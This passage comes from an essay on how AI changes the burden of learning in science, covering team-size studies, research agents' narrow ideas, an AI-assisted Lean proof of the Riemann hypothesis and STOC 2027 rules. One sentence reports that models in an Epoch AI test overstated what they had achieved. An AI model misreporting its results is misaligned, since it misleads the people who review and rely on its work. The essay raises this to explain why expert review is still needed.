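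Most of the evidence also predates the language models that scientists use now. The most common methods in the papers included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for recognizing images. The career analysis excluded scientists who were still publishing after 2022, so it covers almost nobody who used ChatGPT for research. The older methods may have added to the burden, because a geologist who wanted to use one in 2010 had to learn some machine learning or find a partner who knew it. Now the geologist can describe the problem to a language model in ordinary words.

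The growth of North American teams in mathematics and computer science, mentioned earlier, has not changed significantly since 2023. If language models were already replacing teammates on a large scale, teams should have stopped growing or begun to shrink. But projects often take years to reach publication, so the effect of recent models may not be visible yet.

### Narrower science from more novel papers

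Hao and colleagues placed papers on a map of scientific topics and found that a sample of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less of it than a sample of similar non-AI papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another. AI research seems to be more concentrated mainly because AI methods work best where scientists have already collected a lot of data.

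*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined over a million papers and reached a more favorable conclusion. It counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Those that applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new concepts.

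If AI supplied expertise from outside a researcher's field, one would expect new combinations of fields. But a paper that applies a neural network to earthquakes combines computer science with geology by definition, so it may look novel even if hundreds of geologists have done something similar. One of the measures also counts citations over ten years, and papers written with today's language models are too recent to have ten years of citations.

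Both studies can be right, because AI could broaden the range of ideas each scientist draws on while narrowing the range of topics scientists study collectively. If 100 geologists apply neural networks to the same earthquake records, for example, each paper may combine ideas in a way that is unusual for geology, while the papers together cover very little of the subject.

### AI research agents

People are born knowing nothing and can't copy what others have learned, so each new scientist has to learn a field before advancing it. A company that has trained an AI model can run thousands of copies that all start with the same knowledge. If AI did the research, the time people need for learning would no longer limit the pace of discovery.

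However, knowing the literature may not be enough to advance it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

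The models had presumably absorbed more of the machine learning literature than any person could read, so they are unlikely to have failed for lack of background knowledge. They may have lacked judgment about which experiments to try, or persistence with ideas that didn't work at first. Although this was only one task and models have been improving quickly, the result suggests that knowing the literature is not enough to make someone a good researcher.

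AI agents also tend to stay close to what they have just read. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields. For each idea, the researchers gave the agent five related papers and told it to propose something novel. Most of the systems could also search for other papers. The researchers then measured how much the ideas differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical.

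| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less varied than human papers. They were less varied in all of the 12 fields except mathematics.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human papers in the second row were later ones that cited at least one of the five starting papers, and authors often cite a paper in passing when they are working on something different. An agent given five papers on pancreatic cancer will naturally write about pancreatic cancer. Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. But the fifth, GPT-5.4, was much more capable, and its ideas were even less varied than the average.

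These models had learned about all 12 fields but made little use of that breadth. A human specialist proposes narrow ideas partly because she knows only one field. The agents' narrowness must have another cause, perhaps the way people prompt them, and better instructions might reduce it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI has had far more success in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

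The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. Human experts had to check only the statement of the hypothesis, a short passage they had already vetted. People therefore had to learn very little, relative to the proof's length, to trust it.

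Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, though many people had expected it to need a deep new insight. If so, people already had the necessary ideas in 2026 but had not managed to combine them. The burden of knowledge could explain this, since no one can master all the mathematics that might be relevant. But even someone who had mastered it all might not have lived long enough to try the combinations. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a human could. The comparison suggests that lack of time to search held people back more than lack of knowledge did.

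### The burden of understanding the results

The proof left mathematicians with much to learn. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes. Alpöge published no version in ordinary language. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke; the actual figure was about 60,000.

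The amount to learn soon began to shrink. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein also used AI to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, which reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but does not yet prove them. On December 2, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that leaves only one estimate to work out.

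This compression was remarkably fast, and AI did much of it. Mathematicians have often taken decades to turn a difficult proof into something a graduate student can follow. If AI can simplify discoveries as fast as it makes them, people may end up with less to learn than they have now. If it can't, the burden will shift from learning existing results before a discovery to understanding new ones afterward, and results that nobody understands will accumulate.

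Whether this matters depends on what people want to do with the results. Number theorists had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Those theorems are now established, and people can use them without reading the 17 million lines. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must by definition give people insight. One can define the word that way, but the computer checks have still established that the hypothesis is true.

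Cohn makes a stronger argument for understanding, based on its usefulness. People choose the next question, and they choose badly when they don't know why the last answer is true. In the essay's title, Cohn compares unexplained proofs to "technical debt", a programmer's term for shortcuts that save time now but create work later. This argument is convincing as long as people set the direction of research. It would be weaker if AI systems could build on proofs that no human understood and still produce mathematics that people found valuable.

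In most sciences, people also need to understand the subject to tell whether a result is right. No computer program can check a claim about how a drug affects the liver the way Lean checks a proof. In Epoch AI's test, the models' reports overstated what they had achieved, and someone had to know enough about training methods to notice. A reviewer in immunology needs much the same background as the person who did the work, so AI that produced ten times as many findings could increase the demand for highly trained people.

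Theoretical computer scientists have begun to deal with this problem. STOC, one of their leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the previous two meetings received.

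These rules are meant to keep part of the burden. Authors must learn a result before they can explain it on video, so human learning again limits how many papers one person can present. The requirement is still much lighter than the old one, since following an argument is usually easier than discovering it. A well-rehearsed video may also hide gaps that an hour of questions would expose.

### Whether junior researchers would still learn

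For people to check and direct AI research, some must still reach the frontier, and most scientists get there by working in junior posts. The teams that Hao and colleagues studied had 0.90 fewer junior members when they used AI, but only 0.43 fewer established ones. This suggests AI replaced labor more than expertise, because a team that lacked a specialty would usually look for an established specialist.

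Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer research jobs. With 1.99 junior scientists per paper instead of 2.89, science would have to produce 45 percent more papers to offer them as many authorship places. Scientists who use AI do publish more. Whether laboratories would spend the savings on more projects or hire fewer people depends mostly on their funding.

Science could also lose many junior posts without running out of candidates for senior ones. Fewer than one in ten US graduate students become faculty members, so if student numbers fell by 31 percent and the number of faculty posts stayed the same, there would still be about seven students for every post. A small specialty with only two or three students a year would be in more danger, because it might have no students in some years and then nobody to teach the next group.

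The larger risk is that junior researchers keep their jobs but learn less. Author contribution statements show that junior scientists begin mainly with technical work, such as running experiments and analyzing data, and gradually take on more of the thinking and writing. If AI did the analysis, a student might start designing studies in her second year instead of her fifth. But she might also never learn how an analysis goes wrong, and so fail to recognize a bad one when she is in charge.

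The tutor trials suggest that the outcome depends on how supervisors use AI. Maryland students who could ask for solutions participated less in their courses, while students at the 19 universities learned more from tools their instructors had designed. Most of those tools made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. A supervisor could do the same by having students analyze a dataset themselves before comparing their work with an AI system's. This would slow the project, which a laboratory competing for its next grant might not accept.

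Any damage would take years to appear. Junior scientists who don't use AI take almost nine years on average to become project leaders, so poor training in 2026 might not become obvious until the mid-2030s. By then, many of the scientists who learned to work without AI would be close to retirement.
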